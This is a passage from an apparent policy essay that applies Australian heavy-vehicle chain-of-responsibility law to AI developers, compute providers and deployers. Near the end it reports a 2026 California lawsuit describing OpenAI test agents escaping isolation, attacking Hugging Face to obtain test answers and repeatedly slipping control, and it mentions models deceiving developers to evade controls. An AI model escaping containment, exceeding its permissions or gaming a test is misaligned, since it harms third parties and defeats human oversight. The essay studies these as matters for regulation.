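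Such findings are hard to apply to a whole industry. A company that pays more can attract safer and more experienced drivers from its competitors, but companies cannot all do this at once. A minimum rate might still keep good drivers in the industry and reduce the pressure to work long hours, but the effect could be smaller than a comparison between companies or drivers suggests.

New South Wales has the longest experience of this approach. Since 1979, its Industrial Relations Commission has been able to set minimum terms for owner-drivers who are not employees. A 2017 determination sets hourly and per-kilometre rates, rest breaks and minimum earnings. In a 2022 study that Belzer and Peetz summarise, Peetz found that since 1989 fatal crashes involving articulated trucks in the state had fallen about twice as fast each year as other fatal crashes there, and as fatal crashes in the rest of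 Australia. He estimated that the system had saved more than 205 lives.

This is the most favourable evidence for any of the laws discussed here, but the figures start ten years after the pay system began, so they include no period before it for comparison. New South Wales also adopted chain of responsibility in 2005, so some of the effect attributed to the pay system may come from that law or from other measures aimed at trucks. Belzer and Peetz recommend a further study comparing pay, hours, delivery times and safety in the state with those in the rest of the country.

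The federal government tried something similar in 2012 by setting up the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal. The tribunal's first order, which took effect in April 2014, did not deal with pay. Its second set minimum payments for long-distance drivers and was due to start in April 2016. Some owner-drivers opposed it because they depended on cheap return loads. A truck that has delivered a full load has to drive home anyway, so its owner may accept a small load for less than the usual rate. A minimum rate can make that load too expensive for the customer. Small fleet owners also reportedly threatened to withhold work from owner-drivers if the system continued.

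A new government that had opposed the tribunal from the start abolished it that same month. A review commissioned by the government had concluded that low pay was not an industry-wide problem and that regulation was unlikely to do much for safety. Belzer and Peetz dismiss the official evaluations as political. Either way, the payments order never had time to affect drivers' behaviour, so its abolition is not evidence for or against minimum rates. South Korea introduced minimum trucking rates in 2020 and has since let them lapse, which suggests that such systems are politically fragile, but the New South Wales system has survived several changes of government.

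The latest attempt gives the power to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. Since August 2024 it has been able to make "road transport contractual chain orders", which set standards for everyone in a series of contracts for the same transport work. If a supermarket hires a logistics company, which hires a small haulier, which engages an owner-driver, an order could cover all four. It could not impose duties on a householder who has a sofa delivered, or on employees in their capacity as employees. These orders identify parties by the contracts through which money passes between them, whereas the HVNL mostly identifies parties by what they do, such as packing or loading.

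The Fair Work Commission's *Application by Transport Workers' Union of Australia* (2026) explains how the first order came about. After war in the Middle East disrupted oil supplies, the wholesale price of diesel in Australia rose from 165.4 cents a litre on 27 February 2026 to 310.6 cents a month later. An order normally takes effect at least a year after the Commission gives notice of it, or six months in urgent cases. Parliament quickly created an emergency procedure. The union and an employers' organisation applied on 2 April, and the Commission made the order on 20 April. The Commission's *Road transport contractual chain order issued* (2026) confirms that this was the first order under the new provisions.

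The order required businesses along the chain to adjust their rates every fortnight or twice a month so that hauliers and drivers could recover the extra cost of fuel. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Fact sheet* (2026), a contract that already adjusted for fuel prices could satisfy this requirement, and the parties could take unresolved disputes to the Commission. A customer could break this rule without endangering anyone, so enforcing it does not involve proving that a particular price made a driver speed.

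The obligations lapsed in June 2026, when diesel fell below A$2 a litre, according to FairWork Mate's *Application by Transport Workers' Union of Australia* (2026). As prices rose again, the Commission scheduled a hearing for 28 September on whether to revive or revoke the order. The order had applied for about two months at most, which is too short to detect any effect on crashes. It also dealt only with fuel, not with how long a warehouse may keep a truck waiting or how much time a customer must allow for a delivery.

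## Deciding which AI parties should carry a duty

The HVNL has a closed list of ten parties, so nobody outside it owes the primary duty, however much they affect the journey. An open test would cover anyone able to influence the risk. The drafter of an AI law has to choose between these approaches, or combine them, before writing the duties.

### The same choice in trucking

The trucking industry has argued for more than a decade about who should carry a duty. *Chain of Responsibility Review* (2014), a taskforce report, supported defining parties by role and function and covering anyone with a material role in influencing road transport. The Australian Trucking Association later asked for a non-exhaustive list, because the existing list omitted online freight-matching platforms, facility owners and heavy vehicle repairers. NatRoad's *Submission to the National Transport Commission* called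 for a duty on everyone who influences or controls safety. Both organisations represent trucking operators, who presumably want more businesses to share the responsibility.

Frontier Economics' *HVNL Review Consultation Regulation Impact Statement* (2020) compared two ways of extending the duty to more parties. One kept the existing list of parties and added a general category for parties who influence the safety of transport activities. The other added named parties to the list, such as repairers, truck manufacturers, freight brokers and suppliers of safety technology. A law could also do both.

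Influence is a lower threshold than control, so a prosecutor could establish it fairly easily. How much each party had to do would still depend on its capacity to control the risk. A list of duty holders gives businesses more certainty, and it spares those with no real influence the cost of complying with duties that don't apply to them. But it leaves gaps when new kinds of business, such as Uber Freight, appear.

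Frontier Economics found very little evidence on whether an open test would make roads safer. The benefit depends on whether the parties it would add are behaving unsafely now, and consumer law may already give a truck manufacturer or repairer enough reason to be careful. An open test might lead more businesses to audit one another, which was already a problem under the closed list.

Ministers took a middle course in June 2023. They approved a framework that would allow regulations to place specific obligations on off-road parties outside the list, according to the National Transport Commission's *Heavy Vehicle National Law high-level regulatory framework* (2023), but they did not change the list.

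The argument that lists go out of date is stronger for AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the EU wrote its AI Act before AI agents came into wide use. The Act assumes that responsibility for a system is clearly divided among the people involved and that its risks stay fairly stable after release, and agents fit neither assumption well. The National Transport Commission complained that amending the HVNL can take more than a year, which would be a long time to leave a new kind of AI business outside the law.

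### Five difficult cases

| Party | Closed list of functions | Open influence test |
|---|---|---|
| Company with several roles | Owes the duty for each listed function | Owes the duty for everything it influences |
| Cloud marketplace | Outside, unless the list names marketplaces | Inside |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Inside, if the list covers free releases | Inside, probably along with websites that host copies |
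| Data supplier | Outside, unless the list names data suppliers | Inside, perhaps even if the developer took the data without asking |
| Hobbyist who fine-tunes a model | Inside, unless there is a size threshold | Inside |

Either approach can deal fairly easily with a company that has several roles. Like a supermarket under the HVNL, an AI company that rents out chips, trains models and deploys its own agents would owe a duty for each activity. Under a closed list, however, a group could divide these functions among subsidiaries so that the company that knows about a fault is never the one that has to fix it. An open test could reach a parent company that made the decisions for all the subsidiaries.

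A cloud marketplace lets businesses choose and use other companies' models and agents. It resembles the freight-matching platforms that the ATA wanted to include. The marketplace doesn't train the model or set its task. If it also rents out the hardware, it is a compute provider, but a compute provider's duty might not cover its decision to keep recommending an agent after fifty customers had reported the same fault. An open test would cover that decision, as would a list that named marketplaces, and the list would be clearer.

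The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer has a great deal of influence before publication and very little afterwards, when it can issue a warning or a corrected version but cannot recall the copies. The HVNL's standard already allows for this, because it depends on what a party was reasonably able to do at a particular time. A court could judge the developer on its testing and its decision to publish, and expect much less of it a year after publication.

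A developer might be able to reduce its duty by giving up control. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a similar problem that the legal scholar Noam Kolt found in the law of agency. Liability there depends partly on how much control the principal exercises, so an operator might escape it by failing to control its AI agent. Under the HVNL, a party cannot reduce its duty by signing away its capacity to influence a risk. An AI law would also need to require a party to be able to justify any decision to give up control.

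A duty on everyone who influences an AI agent's behaviour would cover too many data suppliers. A firm that sells labelled claim files to train an AI insurance agent has that influence, but so does a newspaper whose articles a developer copied from the web without permission, and it would be absurd to make the newspaper responsible for the agent's safety. The duty should apply only to businesses that knowingly supply data for training, and only to what they can control, such as the accuracy of the labels and the description of where the files came from.

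Hobbyists are the hardest case. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home to sort recipes should owe no duty under a law with criminal penalties, but someone who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result for thousands of strangers to download may create more risk than a small company does. An exemption for anyone who isn't running a business would cover both people. A better law would exempt private use and small experiments but cover publication, with modest requirements. The HVNL's size threshold for loading managers is a precedent for exempting activity below a certain scale.

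### A list with a limited extension

These cases favour a list of functions that regulators can extend, more than a purely open test. If a breach can lead to prison, as it can under the HVNL, people should be able to tell in advance whether they owe the duty. For AI, the list might cover anyone who:

- rents out computing capacity, above a set scale, for training or running models;
- trains a general model and makes it available, free or for payment;
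- trains an existing model further and either releases the result or puts it to use;
- runs a marketplace for other parties' models or agents;
- knowingly supplies data for training as a business;
- sets an agent to work in a business or public agency.

A final category could cover any other business with material influence over an agent's safety, but only after the regulator had notified it in writing. The word "material", which the 2014 taskforce used, would exclude the newspaper. Requiring notice means a new kind of business could behave badly until the regulator noticed it. That seems acceptable for the sake of certainty, provided the regulator can act within weeks.

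Staff who give an agent its daily instructions should probably not owe this duty. They are much like truck drivers, whose behaviour affects safety but who often have little control over how the business operates. Frontier Economics considered applying the full primary duty to drivers and warned that enforcement agencies might then choose the "lowest hanging fruit" instead of investigating further up the chain. A claims clerk who approves an agent's bad decision would be just as easy a target. A lighter duty to take reasonable care, like the one workers already owe under Australian workplace safety law, would suit the clerk better.

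### Which activities and harms the duty covers

The AI equivalent of the HVNL's "transport activities" would be training, altering, supplying, configuring, supervising and withdrawing a model or agent, together with related business decisions. Those decisions would include a software firm setting a sales target that led it to skip testing, or an insurer reassigning the clerk who checked refusals.

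The trucking definition has a natural limit because it requires a heavy vehicle. An AI law that covered every product with some AI in it would reach spelling checkers and photo filters. The law could instead cover only agents and the models that developers can reasonably expect people to use in agents. Agents here are systems that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. This would leave out some harmful systems that only give advice, but other laws could deal with those.

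The drafter also has to decide which harms count. The HVNL's two most serious categories of offence require a risk of death or serious injury or illness. If an AI law copied this wording, the parties responsible for an agent that wrongly refused ten thousand insurance claims could face at most a charge in the lowest category.

Automated decisions can cause serious harm without an accident. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Blycha and colleagues discuss, calculated welfare recipients' debts by averaging their income, a method that a royal commission found unlawful. The scheme predated today's AI agents, but an agent could repeat the mistake. An AI duty should therefore cover serious financial loss and the wrongful denial of essential services, as well as death, injury and major damage to property or infrastructure.

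The safety duty need not cover every loss. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Contract law is probably enough when a business's own agent causes it losses like these. The duty should protect people who had no say in using the agent, such as the insurance claimant, and leave minor errors to complaints procedures.

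It is harder to decide who should be responsible for deliberate misuse. A developer shouldn't be responsible for every crime that someone commits with its model, any more than a loader is responsible for a driver who steals the truck. But an AI duty could cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to assess, and stop there.

### Why one party's duty may not be enough

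Suppose a developer could build a $2 million safeguard that would prevent $10 million of harm, spread evenly over the 100 businesses that deploy its model. Each deployer would avoid $100,000 of harm, so none would pay the $2 million alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $20,000, and together they would gain $8 million. But each deployer would benefit even if it refused to contribute, and organising a hundred businesses, some of them competitors, takes time and money.

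The developer might still build the safeguard if it could charge more for a safer model, but it would need to recover at least 20% of the benefit to cover its costs. It may not recover that much if customers can't tell whether the model is safer, or if the harm falls on claimants rather than deployers.

A duty on deployers alone might not solve the problem. Under the reasonably practicable test, each of the 100 deployers could successfully argue that spending $2 million to prevent $100,000 of harm was grossly disproportionate. The court might expect them to complain to the developer or look for another supplier, but the safeguard might still never exist. The developer, however, would have to weigh the $2 million against the full $10 million of harm, and would struggle to justify doing nothing.

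A duty on the developer alone has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out precautions that only the deployer can take. Suppose one deployer could prevent a further $200,000 of harm by paying someone $30,000 to check unusual decisions. The developer doesn't know which decisions are unusual in that business and cannot hire the checker. So the developer should have to build the general safeguard, and the deployer should have to pay for the checker.

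### A model of who invests in safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models these incentives mathematically, with one developer and at least two competing businesses that use its AI. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses decide how much safety training to add before competing for customers. More training reduces the cost of accidents, but each addition reduces it by less than the one before.

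The developer's training helps every business, whereas a business's own training helps only itself but suits its needs better. The model combines them as follows:

effective safety training = *k* + *n*^ρ

Here *k* is the amount of data the business uses, *n* is roughly the amount the developer uses, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the developer's data transfers to the business's task. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the developer's training examples are worth 100 of the business's own.

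Each business has a level of safety beyond which further training isn't worth its cost. If the developer provides less than this, the business makes up the difference; otherwise it adds nothing.

Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. For example, the developer might charge a flat subscription fee while the businesses still do some safety training themselves. If the developer has half the bargaining power and ρ is 0.5, the formulas imply that it invests a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's combined profit.

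This shortfall does not make the final products less safe, because the businesses make up the difference. But it is wasteful, since each business pays for work the developer could have done once for all of them. A stricter standard for the developer improves overall safety only if it requires more safety than the businesses would have achieved anyway. The $2 million safeguard is different because only the developer can build it.

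Competing businesses tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer business gains an advantage over its competitors. But competition also reduces their profits, which can leave less to spend on safety.

In the model, a minimum safety standard never reduces overall safety, whether it applies to the developer or to the businesses. A very strict one could drive the developer out of the market or lead businesses to stop using AI. The safety result depends on the model's assumptions. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which Tsoy discusses, weak regulation could lower safety. That model had only one business and represented competition and bargaining less directly.

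The result on liability is the most important for a shared duty. If a legislature divides the existing cost of accidents between the developer and the businesses, nobody invests more in safety, because the developer raises its fees to cover its share and everyone's profits stay the same. Adding new liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also reduces the profits they use to pay for prevention. The first effect is stronger when safety training can prevent most of the cost.

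A law that only spread fines among more parties might therefore achieve little. Under the HVNL, however, each party must meet the full standard whatever the others do. This duty is closer to the model's minimum standard, which increases investment if it is high enough. A developer could still pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but it would have to meet the standard.

The model also assumes that regulators enforce their standards perfectly. A real AI regulator that prosecuted as rarely as the NHVR does might have far less effect. The businesses in the main model are identical, and they bear the cost of accidents through fines or damage to their reputations. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The model shows why responsibility at only one level can be inefficient, but a legislature cannot use it to estimate how much safety a new duty would produce.

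### What existing law already covers

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, test it and document how it works. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system in use. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations.

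A business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. (For general-purpose models, EU guidance uses a threshold of computing power to decide when a fine-tuner becomes a provider.) The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, though it generally has to cooperate with the new one and supply information. Under the HVNL, by contrast, one party's duty doesn't end because someone else acquires a similar one.

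The Act's main requirements will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that settles small insurance claims may well fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

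The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to a wider range of software and, as Blycha and colleagues note, extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, and several companies can be liable for the same damage. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

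It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so it would not help a claimant whose insurer's agent wrongly refused to pay. It also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which would protect most hobbyists.

English law relies more on negligence. In its 2026 work on harm from AI, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality, so liability has to fall on a person or company. In negligence, the liable party is someone who owed the victim a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. If a careless developer's model causes a physical injury, a claim against the developer is at least plausible. If the loss is purely financial, the claimant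 usually has to show that the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. An insurance customer could rely on the contract with the insurer, but would probably struggle to bring a negligence claim against a developer they had never dealt with.

Recent proposals in the United States concentrate on developers of the most advanced models, and California is testing how far existing law applies to them. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify a developer's responsibilities, but only after the alleged conduct has taken place.

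In September 2024, Australia's federal industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and sharing information along the supply chain. The government did not turn them into law. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws, supported by voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. Australia therefore decided, at least for now, against general duties for AI similar to the chain of responsibility in its heavy vehicle law.

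### Would a shared duty blur responsibility?

A shared duty would mainly add to these laws an obligation to prevent harm that applies to several parties at once and doesn't depend on a high-risk label. A regulator could act against a software firm that never tested its claims agent, even if no claimant had yet lost money. The firm could not defend itself by pointing out that the insurer should have tested the agent too.

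Critics could reasonably reply that when many parties share responsibility, none of them knows who has to act. The insurer may assume the software firm is watching for unfair refusals, while the software firm assumes the insurer still has a clerk checking them. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands" and argue that agents increase the differences in what each party knows. They also think requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve the problem. In trucking, uncertainty about the duty led some customers to burden hauliers with questionnaires that may have done little for safety.

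A law that assigned each task to one party would avoid some of this confusion. It would work well for familiar tasks, such as keeping records of an agent's actions, but less well for a risk that arises from several parties' decisions. The insurer would not have learned from any rule about testing that moving its clerk made the software firm's old training data more dangerous. A general duty at least requires both companies to ask what has changed.

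Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the business that uses the AI, while Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A statute could combine these approaches by assigning the most urgent tasks to specific parties while leaving everyone's general duty in place. For example, it could require the deployer to stop an agent that is causing serious harm, because the deployer controls the agent's permissions and can usually act fastest. The developer would still have to correct any fault in the model, and the deployer could not restart the agent merely because the developer was late in correcting it.

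## What the duty would ask of compute providers and model developers

Compute providers and model developers do their work long before an agent refuses an insurance claim. A duty modelled on the HVNL would require each of them to do what is reasonably practicable to keep its own activities safe. That could require a lot of a developer, which can study the model for months, but less of a compute provider, which usually knows very little about the model.

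### What a compute provider can measure

A compute provider knows who is paying, how they pay, how many chips they have reserved and for how long. It usually doesn't know what the customer is computing, because the customer may encrypt the data and the contract normally promises confidentiality. Patterns of use can give a hint, because training a large model tends to keep thousands of linked chips busy together for weeks, while the load from running a finished model rises and falls with the number of people using it.

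The provider can also estimate the size of a training run from its billing records. California's law on the most advanced models, known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the job uses 40% of that capacity:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day

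The customer would pass the threshold after about 58 days. Even at full capacity, which real jobs don't reach, it would take 23 days, so the provider can tell that a shorter rental of this size is not a complete frontier training run. But the customer could split the work between two providers or finish training elsewhere. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts later fine-tuning by the same developer towards the total, and the first provider would have no record of fine-tuning done elsewhere.

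A compute provider's closest counterpart in trucking is the loading manager. A warehouse can weigh a truck without opening the boxes, and can refuse to let it leave. Similarly, a compute provider can identify its customer, measure the size of the job and refuse service. It is less able to tell what the finished model will do. In that respect it is more like a road owner, who normally has no contract with the driver and cannot weigh every truck that passes.

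Even the comparison with weighing is imperfect, because a very large training run is lawful, unlike an overweight truck. The provider can use the run's size only to decide which customers to ask more questions. The container weight declaration may be a better precedent. A customer planning a very large run could declare its purpose, and the provider could rely on the declaration unless its own records contradicted it. If a customer declared a two-month weather simulation and then served thousands of chatbot users from the same chips, the provider ought to ask why.

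### Steps for compute providers

| Step | What the provider needs | When it is probably reasonably practicable |
|---|---|---|
| Check the customer's identity | Name, owners and source of payment | For large rentals |
| Report very large training runs | Number of chips and length of use | Above a fixed threshold |
| Respond to reports of misuse | Staff who can receive a report and examine the account | Always, in proportion to the provider's size |
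| Suspend service | A way to stop one job, and an appeals procedure | When there is credible evidence of serious harm |

The provider already collects much of the identity information to send bills. The extra work is finding out who controls the company that holds the account. For a customer spending millions of dollars, that check costs little compared with the harm a dangerous model could do, but for a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, it might cost more than the rental. A size threshold, like the loading manager's five trucks a day, would exempt the student.

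A compute provider has a weaker claim to ignorance once it receives a report of misuse. Suppose a hospital sends the provider records showing that some of the machines it rents out are attacking the hospital's network. Before that, the provider could plausibly say it had no way of knowing what the job involved. If it kept renting out the machines without investigating, it would be in a similar position to Bitumax, which had three requests for scales on file and did nothing.

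Suspension is the most powerful of these steps and the easiest to get wrong. The suspected customer may also run a service that pharmacies depend on, so closing the whole account could do more harm than the attack. The provider should normally stop only the suspicious job, or cut that job's internet connection, and give the customer a quick way to appeal. A large provider that had never built the means to do this could not easily argue that suspension was impracticable, since it ought to have foreseen the need.

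Customers could reasonably object that these checks invade their privacy. A journalist analysing leaked documents has good reason not to explain the work to a cloud company, and thieves or governments may later obtain the identity records. The size threshold protects most such people, and none of the steps requires routine inspection of a job's contents. False reports of misuse are harder to handle. Anyone with a grudge could file one, so the provider should ask for evidence before it looks inside an account.

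The commercial objections are also serious. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which collected public documents on relationships between about 9,700 organisations, notes that some cloud providers also train models. A developer that had to describe its next training run to its cloud provider might therefore be informing a competitor. It would be better for the developer to report the run's purpose to the regulator in confidence, and for the provider to confirm only the amount of computing.

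Providers may also say that customers will go to a country without checks. The law could cover any provider that serves local customers, just as the HVNL applies to some conduct outside its jurisdiction. This would not stop a developer from training a model abroad and bringing it home. The regulator would then have to rely on the developer's own duty.

### Rules on customer checks so far

Governments have proposed these checks more often than they have adopted them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a model the bill covered, ask what the customer intended to do with it, and be able to shut down that use promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, places no duty on compute providers.

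In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on a separate order he signed in 2021, so they could still go ahead, but the department appears never to have finalized the rule.

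Export controls cover a narrower set of cases. In May 2025 guidance, the US Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would train a model for certain foreign military or weapons purposes. The EU's AI Act has no category for a business that only rents out chips. A drafter who wants to cover compute providers can therefore borrow wording from a vetoed bill and an unfinished rule, but neither has been tried in practice.

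### What a developer would have to do

Blycha and colleagues argue that harm from a model can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the model did, because negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Companies have already published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions, so on this argument an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. It would be enough that the developer knew agents sometimes break out of their limits, even if it had not guessed which website an agent would attack. But most of the authorities for this argument are civil cases, and a criminal court might be less willing to accept it.

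The developer cannot test a model for every business that may use it, but it can test for faults that would matter almost anywhere, such as whether the model ignores limits on its permissions or behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching. This testing should begin well before release, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. A developer may have good reason to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, just as a manufacturer may test a truck with its speed limiter off. But the developer needs to do this in a test environment that the model can't leave, the equivalent of the manufacturer's closed track.

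Telling customers about known failures is probably the cheapest precaution. Suppose the developer knows that its model sometimes invents exclusions when it reads a long insurance policy. A short warning would let the software firm test for this and let the insurer have a clerk check the longest policies. No developer could seriously argue that the cost of a warning was grossly disproportionate to the risk. If it worries that a warning would show attackers how to exploit a fault, it can warn customers privately and withhold the technical details until it has a fix.

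Limits on use require more judgement. A developer could restrict how many actions an agent takes in an hour, or withhold payment tools from customers that have not shown they can supervise them. These limits also inconvenience customers who would have used the model safely, so a developer might sensibly start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. A prohibition in the terms of service would do little to help the developer if nobody checked compliance, just as the timber importer's unused policy did little to help the importer.

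After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, although in the insurance example this could expose claimants' medical records. Automated checks that send only suspicious cases to a person would reduce that problem. A court would probably ask when the developer learned of a fault and what it did next. The developer may need six weeks to correct the fault, but it can warn customers in a day. The developer would have much less control over changes that other companies made to the model.

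### What an ignored safety framework would prove

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. A developer that does not comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only California's attorney general can bring the case.

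The attorney general would need to show what the company promised in its framework and that it did not do it. This should be about as simple as proving that a truck exceeded its axle limit, except that here the company chooses the limit, so a cautious company has a reason to promise little. The California State Assembly noted in an analysis of the bill that it set no particular standards and only required developers to explain how they managed the risks.

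Under a duty like the HVNL's, the framework would be evidence of what was practicable. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test each new model's hacking ability before staff use it widely, then skips the test to save time. Its framework would show that it knew about the risk and a way to reduce it, and had thought the cost acceptable. The company could still argue that it had replaced the test with a better one. If it had made no promise, the prosecutor would have a harder case but could still use competitors' practices to show what the company ought to have known.

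The difference also matters when a developer changes its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently drop a test the week before a release and explain why three weeks afterwards. Under a general duty, the old framework would remain good evidence that the test was practicable. SB 53 would also help the prosecutor because a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years.

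### Frontier laws and proposals compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes most of its structure from California's law, but its requirements for the framework are slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe in detail how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office can make further rules on reporting and publication, so the New York requirements may grow.

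| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; make no false or misleading statements about it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a disclosure of who owns the company | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
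| EU AI Act, for general models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU's rules are the closest to the trucking duty, because a developer must reduce the risks it finds. They presume systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Separate EU rules for general-purpose models require developers to give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. California's public transparency reports can be less informative. They cover matters such as intended uses, restrictions and, for large developers, catastrophic risks, so a developer could leave out a model's tendency to invent insurance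 exclusions.

In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature accepted that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative part of the Act doesn't require them to do so. Both American laws also concentrate on catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Ten thousand wrongly refused insurance claims would almost certainly fall outside that definition.

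The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that SB 53 treats as large. Little public evidence is available yet on how the law works. The state's first anonymised summary of incident reports is due by January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants federal legislation to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Outside evaluators would also work within the companies, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they would have access like an employee's. Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help build the next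 one. Congress has not enacted these proposals.

The wait is more like a truck driver's compulsory rest than like the primary duty, because a court can count the days without deciding what was reasonably practicable. But any fixed period will be too long for some models and too short for others. Trucking law has both fixed rest periods and a general duty, and a law for AI developers could also combine a minimum wait with a general duty.

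Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same objection applies to a shared duty. The reasonably practicable test works best when good precautions exist and companies neglect them. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the useful precaution may be to wait. A court would then have to decide whether the cost of waiting was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

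### The California case against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. At the end of that month, his office announced a formal demand for information in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

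About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI accepts that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and the dispute is about what the company should have known and done.

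The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company:

- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later;
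- failed to follow its own internal policies;
- misled the public about its safeguards.

California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI as saying the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case is at an early stage, and California has not yet proved its allegations.

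The complaint's front page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But an unlawful business practice can support an unfair competition claim, so a breach of SB 53 could become relevant. SB 53 was already in force in July, but the attack may not have counted as a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

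California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Counting each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, could give a far larger figure. The Queensland trucking company's 37 charges raised the same difficulty over what to count. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

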